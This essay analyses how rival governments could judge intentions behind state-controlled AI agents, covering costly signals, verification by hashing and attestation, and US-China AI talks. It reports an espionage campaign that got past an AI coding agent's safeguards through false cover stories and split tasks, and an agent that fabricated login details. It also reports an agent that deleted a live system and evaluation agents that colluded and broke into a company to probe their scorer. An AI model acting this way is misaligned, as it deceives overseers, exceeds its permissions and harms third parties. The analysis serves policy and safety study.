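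Controllers can also choose an agent that already behaves as they wish instead of instructing it to. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose agents by their past die-roll reports, and people preferred dishonest ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment with human agents, in which people could choose who would decide how much money to give away and tended to choose whoever would give the least. An inspector who read only the instructions in such a case would find nothing wrong. She would also need to know which other agents were available and what the controllers knew about them.

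The Americans in these experiments played for at most 60 cents, with no prospect of inspection, so the results are a weak guide to how a defence ministry writes its orders. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest as an open question. Officials who expect inspectors would have another reason to be vague, though they would also have more to lose if an agent misunderstood them.

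### The spies who lied to their agent

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

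The operators falsely told the agent that they worked for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so the agent never had the full context. An inspector who read a single task might have concluded that the controllers were protecting someone's network. This supports the pessimists, whose argument requires only that controllers withhold their plans, and these controllers also lied about their purpose.

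The operators' cover story, that they were a firm testing its client's defences, did not fit the records as a whole, and the attack's persistence eventually led to its detection. The agent had copied private data and sorted it by its value as intelligence, which such a firm would have no reason to ask for. People also stepped in, perhaps four to six times per intrusion according to Anthropic's shorter account of the campaign. They approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. These approvals are better evidence of what the operators wanted than anything they had told the agent about themselves.

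The agent overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and so would an inspector, who might otherwise count thefts that never took place. If B found a note in the memory of A's agent about a successful break-in at one of B's ministries, B should check that the break-in happened before protesting.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the group is linked to the Chinese government but has not set out its evidence for the link, and The Express Tribune described the attribution as still under scrutiny. Anthropic could also see which accounts the group used, so even a correct attribution may rest on something other than the agent's instructions and logs. The case shows that an agent's records can reveal what an operation is for when its controllers have lied to the agent, but not that the records can reveal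 who ordered the operation or what the stolen information was meant to achieve.

### Who stands behind the operator

Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an operation, but by September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was responsible. A single activist had used AI to attack political parties, media and think tanks in Europe on a scale that would once have required a skilled team.

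An agent's targets can reveal something about who controls it. One group in Anthropic's 2026 findings targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in makers of military drones. Anthropic linked the group to Russian espionage partly because of these targets, and its conclusion agreed with public reporting on a known group of hackers. Spies can't disguise their targets as easily as their motives, because they have to direct the agent to the information they want.

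Even so, an agent's targets can be consistent with more than one kind of controller. Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, ran agents that collected foreign military documents in line with a state's intelligence priorities and probed government networks in several regions. This looks like the work of an intelligence service, but two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations, and the intrusions that people carried out by hand were all against victims in China. Anthropic does not say who, if anyone, commissioned the work. Inspectors with the same records could plausibly attribute it to a state programme, a contractor or some ambitious students.

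Sometimes investigators can identify the operator but not the client. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites took different political sides depending on who was paying. Some of the content seemed to serve customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not establish who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The agency presumably wrote the agent's instructions without needing to include its customers' names or reasons.

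In the case of the Central African radio station, an outside investigative project on the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, gave Anthropic the tip that started its inquiry and independently confirmed who was involved. The agent's records contained a lot of evidence of what the operator wanted, but investigators still used other sources to establish who the operator worked for.

Records can also point to the wrong controller. The activist in Europe worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, which mixed the activist's traffic with theirs. Anyone who attributed the activity to the owner of a key would have blamed a victim. If a hostile group took over an agent belonging to A, B might find genuine records of an attack in it and draw false conclusions about A's government.

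### Acts that nobody ordered

In all of these cases, someone wanted roughly what the agent did, but that isn't always so. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A coding agent assigned to repair a routine fault chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. A customer who knew only about the outage might well have suspected sabotage.

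A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

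If the agents' written reasoning was reliable, it is good evidence about why they attacked. It is also some evidence about OpenAI, because one would expect an agent under evaluation, not a company planning a burglary, to try to work out the scorer. Inferring OpenAI's purpose from the agents' goal leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI used a score to measure what its agents could do, and the agents pursued that score in a way its designers had probably not considered, much like the robot and the lava. But the agents' reasoning could not show how much risk OpenAI's managers had knowingly accepted when they set up the test. To find that out, investigators would have to look at the company's own deliberations.

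An outsider without such records may assume, as *Treaty-Following AI* warns, that the controllers ordered the act. If B blamed A's government for an attack it had not ordered, B might break off diplomatic relations or suspend its own treaty obligations.

How often this assumption would be wrong depends on how often agents attack without orders. Suppose 1,000 governments each have an agent, 300 of the governments are aggressive, and a fifth of those order an attack in a given year. That makes 60 ordered attacks. If 2% of all the agents also attack without orders, there are 20 unordered attacks, and a victim who assumes an attack was ordered is right three times out of four. If 10% do, there are 100 unordered attacks, and the victim is wrong more often than not. Frequent unordered attacks would also make it easier for an aggressive government to pass off an attack it had ordered as an accident.

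People do not always read bad intentions into delegation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compares how participants responded to a language model's decisions when another person had chosen to delegate to it and when it had taken over at random. They were about equally generous in both cases, scoring 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour when the delegation was chosen and 0.55 when it was random. If they had resented the choice to delegate, they should have been clearly less generous when it was chosen. But these were strangers in an experiment, and a government that has just lost part of its power grid to a rival's agent would probably be less forgiving.

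B could look for signs that nobody had ordered the attack. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The specialists had most confidence in watching network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. The behavioural signs they favoured were an agent doing far more than its task requires or applying great skill to a trivial aim. Such signs may be visible from outside, but outsiders cannot see many of the most revealing records, such as the logs that providers keep of a model's use. A government whose agent had attacked without orders would have a strong reason to let inspectors in, because the logs might be the only evidence that could clear it.

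Inspectors who found no order to attack in those logs would still have to consider whether A's officials had invited the attack, as the people who turned the dial towards profit invited cheating. The officials' reaction may be more revealing than their instructions. Inspectors could ask whether the agent had attacked before and, if so, whether anyone told it to stop. They could also ask whether the officials withdrew the agent once they learned of the attack, or kept the stolen data and assigned it another target. Officials who let an attack pass without comment may have approved of it, or they may have stopped reading the logs. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions that they never meant to give away.

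## The case for judging controllers by costly signals and institutional limits

When an agent attacks without orders, what its controllers do next is evidence about them, whatever the agent's files contain. Some scholars think B should look mainly for this kind of evidence. A's leaders can often keep their plans out of an agent easily, but giving up money, weapons or legal powers means losing something that leaders who planned to attack might refuse to lose. Giving such things up can be a costly signal, an act that conveys intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

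### Four kinds of cost

In 2021 the political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied his scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Kind of signal | When A pays | Does the cost depend on A's later conduct? | AI example from the brief |
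|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Continued accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, A can earn the cost back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

An act can fit this scheme without being evidence of peaceful intentions. If A spends heavily on testing facilities, B learns that A wants reliable agents, but a government planning an attack would want them too. The same is true of spending on interpretable models, because A recovers the investment through fewer faults whether or not it stays peaceful.

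Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter. A government pays for the shelter now and recovers part of the cost if war comes, because fewer of its citizens die. Building the shelter therefore signals that the government is willing to fight. To signal restraint, A would need a cost that it could recover only by staying peaceful.

### When one side pulls far ahead

Patell and Guest ask whether such signals could work in an especially hard case. Suppose A is about to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. B fears this will give A a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way by every instrument of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt such an advantage is technically possible, but B might start a war to prevent it even if B is mistaken.

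One obstacle to reassuring B is the "power shift problem". A's behaviour today may be a poor guide to what it would do once nobody could resist it, and penalties lose their force as A grows stronger. If AI made A's economy many times larger, a fine that would cripple its budget today might become trivial.

Public promises have the same problem. They work through audience costs, meaning that voters or other governments punish leaders who break their word. A's voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if A had gained from breaking it, and other governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest still expect A to lose something by breaking its promise, since it would be ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered with its reputation intact.

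The type shift problem described earlier also applies, because a signal that was true when A's leaders sent it may be out of date by the time A is dominant.

### Why spending money does not prove restraint

Patell and Guest prove in their appendices that sunk costs cannot reassure B in this situation. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A can spend an amount m on a signal, for example by destroying some of its own weapons. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B waits, A gains its advantage and can use it to dominate B. Domination is worth V to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. It would cost B more than a war, so B will attack if it knows A is aggressive.

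The signal works if restrained governments send it and aggressive ones do not. B can then wait when it sees the signal and attack when it does not.

- A restrained government that sends the signal ends up with −m, and one that does not ends up with −c. It sends the signal only if m ≤ c.
- An aggressive government that sends the signal ends up with V − m, and one that does not ends up with −c. It stays away from the signal only if m ≥ V + c.

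No amount satisfies both conditions, because V is greater than zero. If war means a loss of 10 and domination is worth 50, a restrained government will spend at most 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one will spend up to 60. Restrained governments are therefore deterred by a smaller amount than aggressive ones. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whatever it does with its advantage.

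A state can use sunk costs to show that it will fight. In Fearon's account of mobilisation, a determined state cares more about the disputed territory than a bluffing one does, so it will spend more to be believed. But when a state wants to show restraint, a lying government gains more from being believed than an honest one does.

The proof assumes that both kinds of government mind a war equally, which may be wrong. Suppose a restrained government counts the losses of war as 80 and an aggressive one as 10. The restrained government would then give up as much as 80 for peace and the aggressive one still only 60, so a signal that required giving up 70 would tell them apart. Peaceful leaders plausibly do mind war more, but B would need to know roughly how much each kind minds it and how much domination is worth, and B could hardly settle either number by asking A.

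Tying hands works differently because A is penalized only if it attacks. In the same example, a penalty of 50 would be enough to deter an aggressive government, and a restrained one would lose nothing by accepting it. Both kinds would accept it to avoid a war, so B would still not know which kind it faced, but it would be safe from both. An agent that is too expensive to replace protects B in the same way. Reducible costs have the same threshold, so A could deposit 50 and get it back by staying peaceful.

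Patell and Guest also calculate how large a risk of type shift B can accept. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, L be B's loss if it is dominated, and c be B's loss if it fights. B expects to lose p × L by waiting and c by fighting, so it waits only if p ≤ c/L. If B would lose 100 from domination and 10 from a war, it will accept a risk of at most 10%.

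That 10% limit is stricter than it needs to be, because it is based on assuming that every government that turns aggressive will attack. A penalty that already deters aggressive leaders in A should also deter leaders who become aggressive later, provided they want domination no more than those leaders would. The limit matters only if the penalty stops deterring, either because the new leaders want domination more or because A has grown so strong that the penalty would do it little harm. B should therefore worry less about a change of leaders than about whether the penalty will remain large enough to deter A as A grows stronger.

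### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest describe a more drastic approach, the foreclosure guarantee, in which A takes an action that leaves it unable to dominate B even if A's leaders want to. A could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other states, even when its operators ask. The second option resembles the treaty-following agent.

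B would have trouble relying on either. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to the weights can easily undo much of the training that produces refusals. B would also have to know that A had no other powerful AI hidden. Even an AI that refused to attack anyone might invent, for peaceful reasons, something A's armed forces could use without its help.

A could also have the restricted AI help build an unrestricted successor. The AI might prevent this by assisting only with successors that carry the same restriction. But engineers need to be able to change an AI's goals if something goes wrong, and this design would deliberately make that harder. It could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

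### What each proposal binds

Patell and Guest propose measures that the US government could adopt, short of a full guarantee. Some restrict the people in charge, while others restrict only the AI that those people use.

| Proposal | What it binds | How leaders could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The agent | Retrain the agent or use another |
| Hardware that limits an AI's abilities | Agents that run on that hardware | Use other chips, or weapons that AI has already helped to invent |
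| Appointing restrained officials | Nobody, though it changes who the controllers are | Replace the officials |
| Rules on internal use | Officials, by slowing them down | Change the rules or ignore them |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The president | Exploit gaps in the law, or act covertly |
| Escrow | The government, through a financial loss | Accept the loss or seize the deposit |
| Automatic degradation | The government, through the loss of key assets | Deceive the trigger, or build systems outside it |

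The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. Developers could write that principle into a model specification, the document in which they set out how a model should behave, and train models to follow it. Patell and Guest think this would send a signal even if it were easy to circumvent. Their own result about sunk costs suggests that the signal would be weak, since an aggressive government could add the same sentence just as easily.

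Rules on internal use could make a restriction in the agent's specification harder to remove. A government might require an audit whenever someone removed a restriction, give few people access to unrestricted versions, and publish any change to the specification. Such rules would constrain controllers, because a leader who wanted an unrestricted agent would need more people to cooperate and would find it harder to keep the change quiet. This would make replacing the agent harder, though perhaps only slightly.

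Hardware limits would go beyond attesting which model is running, because the chips themselves would prevent an AI from having certain abilities. Developers of one such technology, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, estimate that it may need several years of work. It would constrain A's leaders only if they had no large supply of ordinary chips.

A president could more easily appoint military and political leaders whose careers show a commitment to other countries' sovereignty. But foreign governments may not notice that commitment, and since nobody has held a position of overwhelming power, no appointee can have a record of restraint in one.

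Patell and Guest also suggest opening up Special Access Programs, the procedures that protect the Defense Department's most sensitive weapons projects. The defense secretary can restrict reports on some programmes to a few people on the congressional committees, and the department could give up this option for weapons derived from AI. A rival might welcome the extra oversight, or might conclude that the United States was close to having such weapons.

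War powers law is the clearest case of a limit on the controllers themselves. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking. By law, a president who does so must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply.

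Reforms would close such gaps only if they anticipated AI. A 2014 bill that Congress did not pass would have required the president to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by AI agents might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. There is another gap in the law on covert action, which requires a president who does not report an operation in advance to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" but sets no deadline.

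B can read another country's laws without inspecting anything. A new president inherits those laws, so a legal limit is more durable than an official's character. Rosato doubts that institutions restrain determined leaders, and the Libyan case partly supports him. But a leader who has to persuade dozens of legislators before an attack is less likely to keep the plan secret than one who has to persuade five generals, so B would gain some warning even if the legislators always agreed.

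### Deposits and automatic penalties

Under escrow, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it attacked a rival. One difficulty is deciding when to return them, because the United States could wait for a fixed return date and attack the next day. Patell and Guest's best answer is a deposit that the owner can keep using. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and run its models on them remotely. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

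The deposit would have to be worth more than domination, which is a lot to ask of any government. If the United States were strong enough to dominate its rivals, it might also be strong enough to take the chips back, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The host would also have to be willing to punish the most powerful state in the world, and the rival could not be sure that it would be.

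Automatic degradation removes the host's choice. If a monitoring system detected that the United States had launched a first strike, it would disable important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. However, an automatic penalty works only if its trigger is reliable. A rival could fake evidence of a first strike to disable American assets before attacking the United States.

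Patell and Guest think these mechanisms go far beyond what governments would accept today, and they are not sure governments should accept them. The measures that would most restrain an aggressive government are therefore the ones governments are least likely to adopt. Patell and Guest hope that several weaker measures together would be enough.

Weak measures that penalize aggression can together deter a government that none of them would deter alone. If domination is worth 50 to A, three separate losses of 20 will deter it, whether or not A accepted them sincerely. As evidence of intentions, however, weak measures add little to one another if an aggressive government can fake them all.

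### Why controllers do not just open their files

B could ask for something more direct, such as the minutes of A's general staff. Opening those files might solve the problem with sunk costs. Suppose it would expose weaknesses, at a loss of 8 to A. A restrained government would accept that loss to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive government would lose the same 8 and still face war, because B would find its plan of attack. It would refuse unless it could first remove the plan from the files or keep a second set.

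Governments rarely make such offers, and Daley summarises an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying with an agreement, but that access may also reveal vulnerabilities that the state could exploit in a later war. The files of A's network-defence agent are an extreme example because they list A's machines, their faults and the attacks the agent failed to stop. If B's inspectors read all this to check that A is peaceful, they also learn how to break into A's networks.

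For this reason, a refusal to open the files is not strong evidence of hostility. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A is aggressive, and that 20% of restrained governments and 5% of aggressive ones would open their files. If A refuses, the chance that it is aggressive rises only to 34%. If A agrees, the chance falls to 10%. B would learn a lot from openness, but most of the restrained governments in this example are too worried about their own security to offer it.

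The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Biotechnology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is highly integrated into industry, so an inspector looking for weapons in a plant sees commercial processes that have nothing to do with them. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, though Daley points out that disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed.

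Large computing clusters fall between silos and fermenters. Satellites can find them because they are big and use a lot of electricity, but the same cluster may train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence on the same day. Agents seem closer to fermenters. They take up no visible space, one model can serve a hospital or an army, and the instructions that distinguish these uses are in the files that controllers least want to show.

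### How better monitoring can prevent an agreement

Daley argues that better technology can worsen the trade-off, although it might also let B verify more while seeing less. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computing. Software that is good at spotting undeclared runs in the records would also be good at inferring other things from those records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in an emergency. A government that hands over records today also has to consider what its rival could infer from them with the software available in ten years.

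An example shows how this could narrow the room for agreement. Suppose B wants an 80% chance of catching a violation, and A is willing to lose at most 10 secrets a year. With B's tools, eight visits a year are enough, and each reveals one secret, so the two sides can agree on anything from eight to ten visits. B then develops better tools that require only five visits, but each visit reveals three secrets. A will now allow at most three visits, so no agreement is possible. If the better tools still revealed only one secret per visit, the range would widen to five to ten visits. The effect of better monitoring therefore depends on whether it raises the number of secrets revealed per visit faster than it lowers the number of visits B needs.

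Domestic politics can make matters worse. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is enough, just as it did not settle the dispute over three or seven inspections. If A restricts access because it fears espionage, B becomes more uncertain. People in B who oppose the agreement can then point to every possible way of cheating and demand more intrusive checks, which increases A's fear of espionage.

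Daley expects only to slow this cycle, not to break it. He wants monitoring systems that separate the answer to the agreed question from all other information, and that let the inspected side check what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile state. Daley also suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before negotiators commit. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

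His argument depends on both sides wanting an agreement. They may want one if each expects the other to keep up, because advance warning then spares both of them damaging surprises. A state that expects a lasting lead has much less reason to take part.

### What the United States and China have done

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a new dialogue on AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the commerce ministry as saying that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for their regular trade consultations. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI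 incidents.

Donald Trump made clear at the time that he did not intend to share much. He told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). One would expect the side in the lead to reason this way if it thought its lead would last.

In a November speech, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. As of 17 November, it was unclear from public statements who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'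 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

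None of this is much of a costly signal so far. Talks take up officials' time, but a government planning an attack could easily spare it. An exchange of testing practices would be useful but would reveal little about either government's intentions, because both want reliable models whatever they mean to do with them. The Shenzhen agreement comes closest to tying hands, because Bessent announced it publicly and breaking it might embarrass the United States. Without a text, though, each government can decide what counts as a major operation or as human involvement, and neither has offered the other a way to check compliance.

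The agreement would also restrict agents more than their controllers, since a president could personally order an attack without violating it. It could still help a victim work out who was responsible. In the earlier example of 60 ordered and 20 unordered attacks, a victim who assumed an attack was ordered would be right 75% of the time. If human control reduced the unordered attacks to five, the victim would be right 92% of the time.

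The costliest act in these weeks, which signalled rivalry, was the US Commerce Department's tightening on 16 November of restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, Bessent's department, helped to write the rule. Such restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are good evidence that the government is serious about keeping its lead, but they do not show what it would do with that lead.

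Patell and Guest still see some value in regular diplomacy, because each meeting gives a rival new evidence about whether the other side's aims have changed. Using the warning channel might also send a costly signal, because a government that reported a runaway agent would be admitting that it had lost control and might have to reveal which of its systems had failed. A hostile government could order an attack and then report it as an accident, so the other side would want the agent's logs along with the warning.

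## Whether the inspected agent is the one that acts

Logs can clear A of ordering an attack only if they come from the agent that attacked, and A decides which logs to hand over. An inspection before any attack has the same weakness. Suppose B examines A's network-defence agent in March, and in June a program running in A shuts down part of B's power grid. The March findings help B only if that program is the agent it examined.

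The case for a binding agent therefore holds only if A is running the agent that B inspected, has no other way to do the same damage, and cannot change or replace the agent quickly. People who think intentions stay hidden doubt that B could ever establish all this, but engineers and inspectors can at least try to check it.

### Checking that the running agent is the inspected one

At the end of the inspection, B's inspectors can record a cryptographic hash of the agent's weights and leave the weights with A. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same number. Changing even one weight out of billions changes the hash. If A later shows B a file with the same hash, it is the file that B examined.

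The weights are only part of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds back the results, and the scaffold supplies tools and memory. B needs hashes of both layers and of the standing instructions, because instructions can make a well-behaved model work against its own users (*AISPA*, 2026). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system that also measures adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing the original file.

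Some of an agent's context changes with every run, so B can hash only the permanent part and must read the rest in the logs. Even the permanent part may soon change. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed sets of standing instructions from 62 vendors and found that they consist mostly of operating details, with much less about values or refusals. If A's instructions are similar, most edits will be innocent, such as a new server name or report format. Each edit would still change the hash, and B would have to read what changed. A could make this easier by keeping its promises to B in a separate file that it never edits.

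A matching hash shows that A still has the file, but A could keep that file in a vault and run something else. Hardware attestation is meant to close this gap by having the chip report what it has loaded. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the parts of such a system on the H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA. An attestation for B might work like this:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip.
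2. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. The protected system then computes hashes of the agent's software, instructions and weights as it loads them.
3. B sends a fresh random number, so that A cannot answer with an old report.
4. The machine returns the hashes and B's number, signed with a key that traces back to the one in the chip.
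5. B checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the inspection.

If they match, B has good evidence that this machine loaded the inspected agent. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests a civilian use, in which the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court after an accident that auditors had examined the same model that was driving.

Estimates of the overhead vary widely. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite about 20% for running a model in the H100's protected mode. *Attestable Audits*, whose prototype ran on ordinary processors, predicts an overhead of at least five times even with suitable AI chips. Ansari judges that attestation strong enough for governing AI still needs research, partly because the protected mode did not yet work across several chips at once, as large models require. His sources for this limit are older, and they also report that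 NVIDIA planned to remove it in its next generation of chips.

Attestation requires B to trust the chip manufacturer, which might be a company in A. A could also use its physical access to the chips to defeat the attestation. Companies developed attestation mainly so that customers could trust rented computers, and a government with its own laboratories is a much stronger opponent than a dishonest rental company. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, an earlier protection system from Intel. *Attestable Audits* proposes running the same check on several manufacturers' hardware so that each side can choose which result to believe, but then a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could expose A's secrets.

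B could also check the agent's work by redoing some of it. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and usually picks each one partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes these choices repeatable by having both sides use the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence. A records the agent's inputs, outputs and seeds. B picks a sample of these records, and a computer that B trusts runs the inspected weights on the same text to see which tokens they would have produced.

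The two versions will not match perfectly, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same model answered the same question 1,000 times with random choices switched off and still gave 80 different answers. But with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. This was enough to distinguish a full model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly after 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and on one of the three models the method had trouble detecting the smallest changes when honest operators used different hardware.

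Rechecking is cheap, since generating a million tokens costs a few dollars and reading them back costs less. A mathematical proof that the model produced each token would give stronger assurance but is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model would take over a month.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for compression, wrong settings and software bugs, the problems a customer worries about. They did not test for a model that someone had retrained to behave differently in a war. Such a model might write nearly the same tokens as the original during ordinary work, so a sample of that work would be weak evidence of whether the model had been retrained. The checking computer also needs the weights, which A may not want to leave with B.

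Without the weights, B would have to judge from the agent's answers alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, report that a trained classifier can tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time, and a larger model from a smaller one in the same family about 80%. Its accuracy in telling full models from compressed copies was around 50%, the same as guessing. A newer proposal, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), gives a trusted auditor secret material for checking the reasoning summaries that users see.

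Guo and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps the weights secret. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which works much like a hash. Auditors then send requests that look like anyone else's and ask the operator to prove afterwards that the answers came from that model. Because the operator has to prove only a small random sample, this slows the service by about 1%. The number of audits needed is

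N = log(η) / log(1 − α × d)

where α is the share of requests that another model answers, d is the chance that auditing one of those answers exposes the switch, and η is the risk of missing the cheating altogether. If an operator cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a false answer has only a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 audits will catch the operator 95% of the time.

Guo and colleagues assume that a company cheats to save money, so it must cheat often. But a government might need to substitute a different agent only once. The table applies their formula to rarer substitutions, keeping the 95% chance of detection.

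| Share of requests that another model answers | Audits needed if each has a 1% chance of exposing a false answer | Audits needed if each always exposes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 300 million | 3 million |

Random checks are therefore good evidence that A normally uses the inspected agent, but they can easily miss a single exception. Attestation is better for ruling out exceptions, because A could easily produce a report for every run. Neither method covers a run on a machine that B doesn't know about.

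### Agents and people outside the inspection

If A attacked through another ministry's agent, a contractor or a team of human hackers, every report from the defence ministry's machines would still match. Reid and colleagues leave aside cases in which people break rules they have agreed to. This is reasonable in guidance for organisations that use agents, but B fears those cases most. A could also copy the inspected agent and give the copy new instructions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system that prevents cloning by tying each running program to a single registered identity, but the system works only for programs inside the protected hardware.

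Arms-control inspectors have dealt with a similar problem by watching declared sites. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck left with a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this as one model for inspecting AI in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar monitoring for data centres and estimates that setting it up would take less than two years because the fences and cameras are already there.

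Such inspectors would notice if A took chips out of a data centre. They might not notice if A moved the agent out, because a model, unlike a missile, can be sent over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the two sides may also want to monitor network traffic for this reason, but does not work out how.

Finding undeclared sites is a separate task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking satellite images and the records of companies that supply specialised parts to data centres, then inspecting suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. These methods work best on big sites, but the paper warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small ones.

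B could use a chip inventory to learn how much computing power A has outside the declared sites. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made the more advanced chips, so it is realistic to count chips as they leave the factory and track them from there. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check roughly where chips are by timing their replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Setting this up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

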